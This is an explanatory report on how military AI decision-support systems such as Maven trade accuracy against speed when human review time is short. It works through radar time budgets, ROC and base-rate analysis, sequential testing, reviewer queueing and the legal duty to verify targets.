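# Accuracy and Speed in Military AI When Human Review Time Is Short

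## Two kinds of error and the time available to decide

Armed forces use software to search sensor data for threats and targets, because there is now far more data than people can look through. A decision support system gathers this data, flags objects and recommends actions, while a person formally decides. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. According to a 2026 report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, one Army corps showed that 20 people using Maven could do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003.

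Human review, in which a person checks the machine's output before anyone uses force, takes time that the situation may not allow. A reviewer who rushes can miss an error that kills civilians or friendly troops, while one who takes too long can let an attack through. How much checking is reasonable therefore depends on the harm each kind of mistake would do and on whether the military has seconds, minutes or hours to decide.

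### One radar track, four outcomes

A warship off a hostile coast detects an object on radar, approaching fast and low over the water. The ship sends an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft are equipped to answer, and gets no reply. The object may be an anti-ship missile, or it may be one of the fleet's own jets with a faulty transponder. In either case the crew can fire or hold fire, so there are four possible outcomes.

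| | The object is an attacking missile | The object is friendly, civilian or harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **The crew fires** | Correct engagement | False positive (false alarm): the ship attacks its own side or a bystander |
| **The crew holds fire** | False negative (miss): the missile may hit the ship | Correct restraint |

The false positive in this example closely resembles a real case. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired interceptors at two American jets returning to their carrier in the Red Sea, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which draws on the Navy's investigation. The first jet had been misidentified as a cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni armed group then attacking ships in the area. The jet's two crew members ejected before the interceptor hit. The second interceptor passed one or two plane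 lengths behind the other jet. The sailors on watch did not know that the cruiser's IFF system was failing, so they took a missing reply as much stronger evidence of a threat than it was.

How readily a crew fires depends on its threshold, the level of evidence at which the system raises an alert or the crew acts. With a lower threshold, the ship stops more missiles but also fires on more friendly aircraft, while a higher threshold has the opposite effect. Reducing both kinds of error requires better evidence.

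The meaning of the evidence also depends on the base rate, the share of all observed objects that are threats. On the night of the Gettysburg incident, the carrier's group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. A fast track with no IFF reply is more likely to be a missile on such a night than on a quiet one, but less likely when the carrier's own jets are coming back to land. Both conditions held at once that night, and a detector tuned for one would give the wrong odds in the other.

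More time would often resolve the uncertainty, since a few more seconds of radar data may show a jet lining up to land. But every delay leaves less time to act. Latency is the delay between an event and the system's output, or between that output and the action. It uses up part of a time budget that runs from the first possible detection to the last moment at which action still works. Sensing, computing, deciding and acting share this budget.

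### Working out the time budget

The curve of the Earth hides a sea-skimming missile from radar until it is close, which limits the time available to decide. *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (National Academies, 2001) explains that low flight shortens the line of sight of radars near the target. The usual formula for the distance to the horizon from a height *h*, given by the engineering reference site RF Essentials, is √(2 × 4/3 × *R* × *h*), where *R* is the Earth's radius of 6,371 km and the factor 4/3 accounts for the atmosphere bending radio waves. A radar 20 m above the water has a horizon of 18.4 km. A missile flying at 5 m adds 9.2 km, so the radar can first detect it about 27.6 km away.

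Suppose the crew needs 10 seconds to confirm that the track is real, and that the interceptor must meet the missile at least 5 km from the ship. Let the interceptor average 900 m/s. The time left to decide is then

(*D* − *d*)/*v* − *d*/*u* − *c*

where *D* is the detection distance, *d* the distance of the interception point from the ship, *v* the missile's speed, *u* the interceptor's speed and *c* the time for confirming the track.

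| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 1,000 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from detection to impact on the ship | 92 s | 27.6 s |
| Time from detection until the missile is 5 km out | 75.3 s | 22.6 s |
| Less the interceptor's flight | 5.6 s | 5.6 s |
| Less confirmation of the track | 10 s | 10 s |
| Left to decide | about 60 s | about 7 s |

The second missile is a little over three times as fast as the first but leaves the crew less than an eighth of the decision time, because confirming the track and flying out to the missile take 15.6 seconds in both cases. Three seconds of extra software latency would take up a twentieth of the decision time against the slower missile and over two fifths against the faster one. The 10-second allowance is an assumption, but *Missile Defense Problem*, by Boord and Hoffman, uses the same figure for a defensive system's reaction time in a worked example and notes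 that a missile at the speed of sound covers 3.43 km in that time.

The calculation also assumes that the missile flies straight at a constant speed, that the ship relies on no other sensor, and that the radar detects the missile as soon as it clears the horizon. The last assumption is optimistic near a coast. Ousborne, in an article from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, warns that sea-skimming missiles combined with radar clutter close to land can overburden many sensors. Raising the radar to 30 m would bring the same missile into view at 31.8 km, according to RF Essentials, which adds 14 seconds against the slow missile and 4 against the fast one. An aircraft overhead could add far more time.

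The calculation also assumes that the ship fires only once. If the crew needs 5 seconds to check whether the first interceptor hit before firing a second, it has to fire the first one earlier. That leaves about 46 seconds for the first decision against the slow missile. It leaves no time against the fast one, because the first interceptor would have to launch before the missile came over the horizon.

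### Decision windows from milliseconds to days

Real crews report having similarly little time. *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles* (Nieberg, 2024) quotes the destroyer's commander, who put the whole sequence at "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds". In that time the crew had to establish whether the missile was inbound and within reach of the ship's weapons, and make sure that nobody was out on deck. *On board HMS Diamond as it faces Houthi attacks* (BBC, 2024) reports that the British destroyer's crew had two minutes from the first warning shout to work out whether a missile flying at over three times the speed of sound threatened them or nearby merchant ships. The two accounts may well start timing at different moments, so the gap between them is weak evidence of any difference between the ships.

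A third figure comes from a model in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020), a study at the US Naval Postgraduate School. The study divides the range of a ship's radar by the speed of a Chinese hypersonic missile, which gives Aegis, the Navy's combined radar and weapon-control system, 1.5 minutes before the missile arrives. This is an upper limit because it assumes that the ship detects the missile at the radar's full range of 310 km.

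On land, the time to decide can be even shorter. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists it as milliseconds for active protection systems, which shoot down rockets and anti-tank missiles just before they strike a vehicle. For the ground-based Patriot air defence system and the guns that defend bases against rockets and mortar shells, it lists seconds. DVIDS (2009), a US military news service, described an operator of one such gun system who had watched the sky for months without an attack. When the alarm went off, the operator had to acquire and track the incoming rockets within seconds.

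Moving ground targets impose a different kind of limit, because information about them goes out of date. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical drone swarm sent against a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the original approval still covers each tank. Preplanned targets, such as a fixed headquarters, allow much more time. CSET describes a 72-hour cycle for planning the US military's daily air sorties.

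| Situation | Typical window | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Active protection of a vehicle | Milliseconds | Americans for Responsible Innovation |
| Guns against rockets and mortar shells | Seconds | Americans for Responsible Innovation; DVIDS |
| Patriot air defence | Seconds | Americans for Responsible Innovation |
| Ship air defence | 9 seconds to 2 minutes | Nieberg; BBC; Jones and colleagues |
| Moving ground targets | Often minutes, until the target moves on | Hypothetical case in Just Security |
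| Warning of a nuclear attack | Minutes | An intercontinental missile flies for about half an hour, and detection and orders use part of that |
| Preplanned targets | Hours to days | CSET |

Physics or the enemy sets the time available to decide in every row but the last, preplanned targets, where the attacker largely chooses the pace. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the war against Iran, said in a remark quoted by CSET that AI tools could turn processes of hours or even days into seconds, and that people would always make the final decision to shoot. Saving that time may have great military value, but a fixed building does not itself require a planner to check it in seconds.

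### From detection to action

American joint doctrine divides the work into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Jones and colleagues broke these into 17 smaller functions and proposed a level of automation for each, from 1, where a person does everything, to 10, where the machine does everything. At level 3 the machine offers options and the operator decides. At level 5 the machine acts after the operator selects its proposal, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the operator. The table applies the steps to the ship's radar track.

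| Step | What has to happen | What the software can do | Suggested level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Notice the object | Search the radar data and raise an alert | 10 |
| Fix | Establish what and where it is | Compare it with a library of known threats and locate it | 7 |
| Track | Follow its course and speed | Merge reports from several sensors into one track | 10 |
| Target | Check for friendly forces nearby and choose a response | Rank threats and list the weapons that could reach them in time | 10 for listing responses, 3 for choosing one and for the check on friendly forces |
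| Engage | Fire | Pass on the order, time the shot and guide the weapon | 5 for the attack itself |
| Assess | See whether the missile is still coming | Estimate the damage and propose a second shot | 7 for the estimate, 5 for the second shot |

The software is better at some of these tasks than others. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, considers AI good at recognising targets, matching weapons to them and estimating damage, but wants people to keep judging proportionality and military necessity. Tracking remains hard when objects fly close together. In a request to industry, the Pentagon concedes that existing tools have difficulty telling such objects apart (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*).

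Jones and colleagues based their levels on their own ratings of how likely and how harmful an error would be, not on trials with crews. They accept full automation of the first detection partly because later steps should catch a false detection. This works only if the later steps bring in new evidence and there is time to use it. On the Gettysburg, the IFF system and the data link should have corrected the mistake, but both were unreliable.

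In the study's 1.5-minute case, an equal split across 17 functions would allow about 5.3 seconds for each, and any function that overran would leave less time for the others. The study modelled every function in this case at level 10, including the choice of response and the check on friendly forces, which it had rated as the riskiest to automate.

### Approving an attack and stopping one

A weapon that must wait for a person's approval before firing is often said to have a human "in the loop". With a human "on the loop", the weapon engages targets by preset rules and the person can only stop it, which is also called supervised automatic mode.

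The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) distinguishes weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups "that have been selected by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself, but its operator can intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The directive does not require approval of each shot, and Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls it a myth that US policy requires a human in the loop. Most autonomous weapons need a special review by senior officials, but supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt if they target objects such as missiles rather than people. Just Security reports that in 2026 the White House ordered the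 Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

*BAE Systems tests autonomous weapon control on retrofitted fast boat* (Bahtic, 2026) describes a test in which a human operator identified a vessel as a threat and authorised the attack. The system then controlled the gun and hit the target from about a kilometre away. The hardware rarely determines whether a human must approve an attack. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission alone, but its maker's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final call to attack or abort.

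If the person does nothing, whether from doubt, distraction or lack of time, a weapon that needs approval won't fire and a real missile will get through, while a weapon that fires unless stopped may hit a friendly jet. A crew with 60 seconds to decide may seldom fail to act, but a crew with 7 seconds often will, so the weapon's default setting will often determine whether it fires.

An order to stop also has to get from the person who sees the mistake to the person or machine that is firing. The Gettysburg ran into this difficulty even though its captain, rather than an automatic mode, decided to fire. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that a lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown a missile, and that a voice on the radio then called, "Stop shooting at us." Word of possible friendly fire spread over the next minutes, but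 nobody gave an order to stop firing.

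## How accuracy, delay and review capacity trade against each other

A crew that wants fewer mistakes can demand stronger evidence before it acts, but it will then miss more threats. It can also wait for more evidence, which takes time, or have a person check the machine's output, which can leave a backlog of unchecked alerts. Simple models show how large these effects are and how quickly they grow. The inputs below are illustrative, not measurements of any fielded system.

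### The ROC curve

Detection software usually gives each track a score. Threats tend to score higher than harmless objects, but the two groups overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate (the share of real threats that raise an alert) against the false alarm rate (the share of harmless objects that do) for every possible threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, while better evidence raises the detection rate at a given false alarm rate.

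The ROC curve comes from radar engineering. Huijzer.xyz's *The history of the ROC curve* (2024) finds that the name first appeared in American reports of 1953. It finds no evidence that the curve was used in the Second World War, to which many accounts date it, and says British operators judged the trace on their screens by eye. Acoustics Today (2021) traces the underlying theory to the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan. Three of its founders, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), asked in *The theory of signal detectability* how an observer should decide whether a varying voltage is noise alone or a signal plus noise. Their ideal observer calculates how many times more probable the reading would be with a signal present than without one. It reports a signal when this likelihood ratio is above a chosen level.

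A single accuracy figure doesn't show the threshold chosen for raising alerts, as *Basic Principles of ROC Analysis* points out for medical tests. It can also mislead. If 10 of 1,000 tracks are hostile, software that never raises an alert is right 99 percent of the time but misses all 10.

A more useful summary is *d'* (pronounced "d-prime"), the distance between the average scores of threats and harmless objects, measured in standard deviations. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, *d'* determines the whole ROC curve. A detector with a *d'* of 3.3 can catch 95 percent of threats with a false alarm rate of 5 percent. If its threshold is raised to bring the false alarm rate down to 1 percent, it catches only 83 percent of threats.

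### Rare threats and false alerts

The ROC curve does not show which threshold to pick. In a 1953 book quoted by Huijzer.xyz, the British radar theorist Philip Woodward wrote that the right balance may depend on prior probabilities (here, the base rate) and on "the kind of disaster which would result from mistakes".

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 tracks are hostile and the detector runs at 95 percent detection and 5 percent false alarms. It flags 9.5 of the hostile tracks on average. It also flags 5 percent of the 990 harmless ones, which is 49.5. The crew therefore gets 59 alerts, of which only 16 percent are real. In general, the share of alerts that are real is

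*πs* / (*πs* + (1 − *π*)*q*)

where *π* is the base rate, *s* the detection rate and *q* the false alarm rate. The table moves the threshold of the same detector.

| False alarm rate | Detection rate | Alerts per 1,000 tracks | Share of alerts that are real | Threats missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97.8% | 109 | 9% | 0.2 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 | 16% | 0.5 |
| 1% | 83% | 18 | 46% | 1.7 |
| 0.1% | 58% | 7 | 85% | 4.2 |

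Most of this detector's alerts are real only when it is set to miss about a fifth of the threats or more. If hostile and harmless tracks were equally common, 95 percent of its alerts would be real at the 5 percent setting. A test on a balanced set of images is therefore a poor guide to how far a crew should trust an alert when hostile tracks are rare.

Computer security has the same problem. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that false alarms, more than missed attacks, limit how well software can detect network intruders, because nearly all the activity it screens is legitimate. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that most machine-learning detectors still had false alarm rates of around one in a hundred. If only one event in 10,000 were an attack, about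 99 percent of such a detector's alerts would be false, even if it caught every attack.

People often judge these odds badly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the standard example of breast cancer screening, where 1 percent of the women tested have cancer. If the test detects 80 percent of cancers and falsely flags 10 percent of healthy women, only 7 percent of the women it flags have cancer. Someone who ignores the base rate takes a positive result as near proof. Rarity also affects people who search the raw data themselves. In the experiments in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed more of the cases they were looking for when those cases were rarer, and raised more false alarms when they were common. A reviewer may therefore trust each alert too much and also miss threats that triggered no alert.

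### Setting the threshold by cost

Decision theory handles Woodward's "disaster" by giving each error a cost. Let *p* be the probability that a track is a threat, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, and holding fire one of *p* × C_FN. Firing is the cheaper choice when

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false positive, the crew should fire at any track with more than a 1 in 21 chance of being a threat, or about 5 percent. This rule requires the system to be well calibrated, so that one in 20 of the tracks it rates at 5 percent are hostile.

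Under this rule, the crew would fire at all 59 alerts, since each has a 16 percent chance of being real. They would hit about 50 harmless objects to stop 9 or 10 threats. A crew that could see the calibrated scores behind the alerts would set its threshold where a track just above the line has a 5 percent chance of being hostile. For this detector, that means 1.7 percent false alarms and 88 percent detection. The crew would then fire at 25 tracks, 16 of them harmless, and let 1.2 threats through. If a false positive counts as one unit of harm and a miss as 20, showing the crew calibrated scores instead of bare flags reduces total harm from 59.5 units to 41.

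Still, no navy would accept 16 attacks on harmless aircraft in one night for the sake of efficiency. The answer depends on how much worse a miss is than a false positive, which nobody can measure. A crew that sees only flags should fire at all 59 tracks if a miss is six times as bad, and at none if it is five times as bad. The rule also combines harms to sailors, who have accepted some risk of attack, with harms to airliner passengers, who have not.

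The rule also fits legal duties poorly. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has signed but not ratified, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to presume that a person is a civilian when in doubt. An attacker cannot satisfy the duty to verify by arguing that missing a real target would do great harm. The law does require attackers to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, but this applies to bystanders near a lawful target and does not make it lawful to attack the bystanders themselves.

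The best defence of the rule is that any threshold implies a ratio between the harm of a false positive and the harm of a miss, even if nobody states it. A crew that fires only when it is 90 percent sure behaves as if a false positive were nine times as bad as a miss. Writing the ratio down lets commanders and lawyers argue about it before an attack. They can also treat the legal duties as fixed limits and use the ratio only to choose among the thresholds those limits allow.

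The rule causes less trouble when the decision is only whether to alert someone. A false alert takes a minute of attention, so a low alert threshold makes sense, and the crew can keep a much higher threshold for firing. The number of alerts people can check limits how low the alert threshold can go.

### Confirming a track over several scans

Waiting can reduce both errors at once. In network security, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies because acting on every signal is costly and ignoring signals makes the detector useless. Radar trackers often apply a simple version of the idea, confirming a track only if it shows up in, say, three of five scans. If each scan raises an alert with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of at least three alerts in five scans is

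10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

A false alarm rate of 5 percent per scan falls to 0.12 percent, and a detection rate of 80 percent rises to 94 percent. The table shows that many tracks pass before the fifth scan.

| | Harmless tracks confirmed | Hostile tracks confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| By the third scan | 0.01% | 51% |
| By the fourth scan | 0.05% | 82% |
| By the fifth scan | 0.12% | 94% |

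Among 1,000 tracks with 10 hostile, the crew would now get about 9.4 real alerts and 1.1 false ones, so 89 percent of alerts would be real. With a scan every 2.5 seconds, the fifth scan comes 10 seconds after the first, which is the time the warship's time budget allowed for confirmation. A radar that scans every 4 seconds would take 16 seconds to reach the fifth scan. Against the faster missile, that would reduce the time left to decide from 7 seconds to 1.

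The improvement depends heavily on the scans being independent. Suppose that 1 percent of harmless tracks look hostile on every scan, perhaps because of a broken transponder, and that random noise accounts for the rest of the 5 percent. The five-scan false alarm rate is then 1.1 percent, about nine times the figure for independent scans. Further scans cannot bring it below 1 percent, because the same fault affects every scan. The Gettysburg's IFF failure was of this kind, so querying the same jets again through the failing system added little evidence. A different sensor, or a call to the pilot, could have added much more.

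Voting can reduce accuracy when a single scan is wrong more often than right. If each scan detects only 40 percent of threats, the three-of-five rule detects 32 percent. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* found the same pattern among people. Pooling more judgments reduced errors in almost every condition, but not where individuals missed more than half of the rare cases.

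### Wald's sequential test

A fixed number of scans wastes time on easy cases. The alternative is to stop once the evidence is strong enough, an idea that grew out of wartime weapons testing. In Milton Friedman's account, reproduced in QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, the Navy wanted to find the better of two projectile designs through a series of paired trials. Friedman's colleague Allen Wallis suggested that a test slightly less efficient at full length could make up for it with "a good chance of terminating early", according to a letter quoted in Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020). The statistician Abraham Wald turned this into a general method and published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

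The observer keeps a running total of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Each look raises the total if the evidence favors a threat and lowers it if the evidence favors a harmless object. The observer declares a threat if the total reaches an upper boundary, declares the object harmless if it reaches a lower boundary, and otherwise looks again. For a false alarm rate *α* and a miss rate *β*, the boundaries are about ln((1 − *β*)/*α*) and ln(*β*/(1 − *α*)). If both error rates are 10 percent, the boundaries are about plus and minus 2.2. If both are 1 percent, the boundaries are about plus and minus 4.6.

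With a separation of *d'* per look, the total moves by *d'*²/2 on average towards the correct boundary. If both error rates equal *ε*, the expected number of looks is therefore about

(1 − 2*ε*) × ln((1 − *ε*)/*ε*) ÷ (*d'*²/2)

The table compares Wald's test with one that fixes the number of looks in advance. It uses *d'* = 1 for each look, which is much weaker than a look from the detector above.

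| Both error rates | Average looks, Wald's test | Looks needed if the number is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5 | 7 |
| 1% | 9 | 22 |
| 0.1% | 13.8 | 39 |

Cutting both error rates from 10 to 1 percent takes about two and a half times as many looks. Sharper sensing that doubles *d'* cuts the expected number of looks to about a quarter. The formula slightly understates this number because the total usually overshoots the boundary. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer looks on average.

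That proof concerns averages, and some cases take far more than nine looks. It also applies only when the looks are independent and the observer can keep looking for as long as necessary, which *Sequential Density Ratio Estimation for Simultaneous Optimization of Speed and Accuracy* (2020) assumes in setting out the theory. A crew under attack may run out of time, and its looks may not be independent.

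### Deciding before a deadline

If the crew with 7 seconds to decide about the faster missile gets one independent look per second with *d'* = 1, it cannot get both error rates below about 9 percent, even using all seven looks. No stopping rule can beat that limit, because stopping early only discards evidence. The crew can reduce one error rate further only by accepting a higher rate of the other.

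A deadline also changes how much evidence the crew should demand at each moment. Early on, an undecided crew can wait, because another look may settle the matter. At the last look, waiting no longer helps, so the crew should apply the cost-based threshold within legal limits. Frazier and Yu (2007), in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing Under Stochastic Deadlines*, showed that for many kinds of deadline, including uncertain ones, the best threshold falls steadily as time passes. *Opportunistic Detection Rules* (2016) treats the forced decision at a known deadline as a shortened version of Wald's test. *CC-AOS* (2026) describes the usual way to solve such problems, which is to find the best choice at the final look and then work backwards one look at a time.

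Rules designed for the long run can therefore perform badly under time pressure. Clerico, Wegel and colleagues (2026), in *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing*, study tests that limit false alarms no matter when the observer stops. The usual advice is to gather evidence at the fastest long-run rate, which in simple cases amounts to Wald's test. They instead choose the strategy that maximises the expected value of detection, where that value depends on when detection comes. If a detection is worth nothing after a fixed deadline, the best strategy in the simple case comes from the classical problem of maximising detection with a fixed number of observations and a capped false alarm rate. The method also covers cases where the value of detection falls gradually. Military deadlines are often like this, since an interceptor launched late may still work, but with lower odds.

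Suppose a crew gives a track a 10 percent chance of being hostile, a miss is 20 times as bad as a false positive, and the crew can either fire now or take one more look with *d'* = 1. If a false positive counts as a loss of 1, firing now has an expected loss of 0.9. Looking again, then firing only if the chance is above the 5 percent threshold, lowers the expected loss to 0.75 if the delay does no harm. Waiting is therefore better only if it reduces the chance of stopping a real missile by less than about 8 percentage points.

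If the crew had already put the chance at 50 percent, the extra look would have almost no value, because it would rarely lower the probability enough to change the decision. But if both errors were equally harmful, the same look at a 50 percent track would cut the expected harm by more than a third. The value of more checking therefore depends on where the decision threshold lies as well as on the quality of the check.

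Shared errors weaken the case for waiting even when there is plenty of time. With 60 independent looks, the crew facing the slower missile could in theory get both error rates down to about one in 19,000. But if a fifth of the variance in each look's error came from a cause common to all of them, such as a badly aligned radar, no number of looks could bring both error rates below 13 percent. A crew that ran Wald's test as if the looks were independent would stop after about 11 looks on average and wrongly believe that its error rate was 1 percent.

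### The reviewer's queue

People need time to check each alert, and their total time is limited. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that Army leaders hope units using Maven will make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people split that work equally and took no breaks, each would have 72 seconds per decision. This is an illustration, not an Army standard, because it combines the hourly goal with the team size from a separate event, Maven's best-known demonstration.

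An average of 72 seconds does not mean that a case gets an answer in 72 seconds. Cases arrive irregularly and some take longer than others, so they pile up behind a busy reviewer. In the simplest queueing model, cases arrive at random at an average rate *λ*, one reviewer handles them in order at an average rate *μ*, and handling times vary randomly (in an exponential distribution). The average time from a case's arrival to its completion is

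1 / (*μ* − *λ*)

For a reviewer who can handle 60 cases an hour, the delay grows as follows.

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average delay per case | Cases that take over 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 2 minutes | Almost none |
| 50 | 83% | 6 minutes | 4% |
| 55 | 92% | 12 minutes | 19% |
| 58 | 97% | 30 minutes | 51% |

The reviewer averages one minute per case in every row. Going from 50 to 58 arrivals an hour adds 16 percent to the workload but makes the delay five times as long. These delays are long-run averages, and a queue near its limit takes many hours to reach them. Above 60 arrivals an hour, the backlog grows for as long as the load lasts. A moving target spotted 20 minutes ago may have left by the time the reviewer reaches its case.

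When 20 people handle 1,000 cases an hour, each person's share is also 50 an hour. If each reviewer has a separate queue, the average delay is 6 minutes. If all 20 take the next case from a common queue, it is about 66 seconds, including 6 seconds of waiting. At 58 arrivals per person an hour, a common queue cuts the average delay from 30 minutes to a little over 2. The full reduction requires that any reviewer can judge any case, so teams that split the work by region or type of sensor lose part of the gain.

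Attacks also tend to come in bursts, so average rates understate the peak workload. If 200 alerts arrive together and each takes a minute to check, 20 reviewers need 10 minutes to clear them. That may be acceptable for a list of buildings, but a ship's crew with a minute to decide could check only the first 20. The order in which reviewers see the alerts then matters more than their average speed.

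The detector's alert threshold affects how many cases enter this queue. Suppose one reviewer, still able to handle 60 cases an hour, receives the alerts from 1,000 tracks an hour. At the 5 percent false alarm setting, 59 alerts arrive each hour and the average delay rises towards an hour. At the 1 percent setting, 18 arrive and the average delay is under a minute and a half, but the detector misses 1.7 threats an hour instead of 0.5. The more sensitive setting detects more threats, but the reviewer would decide on many of its alerts too late to be useful.

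Collecting more evidence before each alert can shorten the queue with less loss of detection. The three-of-five rule takes up to 10 seconds for extra scans but sends the reviewer only about 11 alerts an hour, which keeps the average delay to about 73 seconds if the scans' errors are independent. Other designs reduce the reviewer's workload by passing on only uncertain cases. Faster review could also help. At 30 seconds per case, the average delay would be about a minute with 59 alerts an hour, but this is an improvement only if a 30-second check catches roughly as many errors as a 60-second one.

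## The case for acting faster and accepting more errors

If a missile launcher drives away while an officer is still checking what it is, its crew may fire at someone the next day. People who want faster decisions count that attack as harm caused by the check. Such losses are easy to overlook because a strike on the wrong target may lead to an inquiry, but a late strike usually doesn't.

### Why delay causes losses

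American planning for air attacks shows how long the delays can be. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (*Beyond Targeting*, 2026) explain that planners lock the target list 36 hours before the aircraft fly, so an attack comes three or four days after headquarters gives its guidance, even when everything works. One of them saw General Tommy Franks grow frustrated with this during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when a couple of dozen known targets suddenly became urgent and he could not swap them into the next day's plan. A separate process handles unexpected targets, but only a few aircraft are kept ready for it.

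Attacks can also involve more weapons than people can assess one by one. Admiral Cooper said Iran launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the early days of the 2026 war, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. He credited AI tools with helping leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

The idea that the faster side wins owes much to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who described combat as a repeated loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A side that completes the loop sooner changes the situation while its opponent is still reacting to the previous one. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that Admiral Paparo, the US commander in the Pacific, has said AI can bring "decision superiority". The advantage shrinks if many fast decisions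 are wrong, since a missile that hits a decoy or a bystander is no longer available for a real target.

Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made speed official Pentagon policy in his AI strategy memorandum of January 9 (Department of War, 2026). "Speed wins," he wrote, and he told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which in AI research means that a system does what its makers intend. The passage concerns how quickly the military adopts AI, not how sure a crew must be before it fires. Hegseth ordered monthly reports on how fast projects deploy their software, and wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. He also created a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute.

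The policy could still affect how many mistakes crews make, because Hegseth listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes a speech in which he called barriers in these areas "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". A unit that keeps receiving new models has less time to learn where each one fails. Hegseth wants units to learn by using the software, report problems within days and receive corrections "faster than the enemy can adapt". Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China’s Diffusion Model* (2026) describes the premise as a belief that whoever learns and fields fastest will win. This can work well in exercises, where a mistake wastes a practice round, but in combat a unit may first discover a fault when it attacks the wrong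 people.

### How much error speed is worth

An example with invented numbers shows what a commander gains and loses by skipping human review. Suppose software flags 100 vehicles as missile launchers, and 90 of them are. Each vehicle stays where it is for a random time that averages 30 minutes. Reviewers would reject nine of the ten harmless vehicles and none of the launchers.

| | Launchers hit | Launchers that escape | Harmless vehicles hit |
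|---|---|---|---|
| Attack after 1 minute, no review | 87 | 3 | About 10 |
| Attack after 20 minutes, with review | 46 | 44 | Fewer than 1 |
| Attack after 5 minutes, with the same review | 76 | 14 | Fewer than 1 |

Attacking immediately destroys 41 more launchers than the 20-minute process but also hits about nine more harmless vehicles. It does less harm overall only if hitting a harmless vehicle is less than about four and a half times as bad as letting a launcher escape. Even then, the legal duty to verify targets may prohibit it.

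The 5-minute process catches 30 of the launchers that would escape under the 20-minute one, and the reviewers check just as carefully. If most of the 20 minutes is spent collecting data and passing it between offices, a commander can reduce that time before shortening the review. Supporters of the Maven Smart System make much the same argument for it.

### What Maven speeds up

Maven brings work that used to involve many separate systems into one on-screen map. The table shows how a target moves through Maven, and is based mainly on *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research centre.

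| Step | What Maven does | Delay it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents | Consulting unconnected systems, sometimes on printouts |
| Detect | Marks possible targets in images with a yellow box | Searching footage by eye |
| Validate | Shows the label to an analyst, who accepts or rejects it | Finding the right image, though the analyst still has to judge it |
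| Match | Ranks the available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel | Finding out which units are in range and what they carry |
| Approve and order | Carries the request up the chain of command and, after approval, sends the order to the firing unit | Retyping target data into another system |
| Assess | Shows images of the result and stores damage reports | Returning results through separate channels |

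The first delay comes from the amount of data. In 2022 the technology chief of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of Maxar's images. The second delay comes from gathering the relevant data. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled that staff used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. The third delay comes between finding a target and attacking it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that people used to move detections by hand through eight or nine systems.

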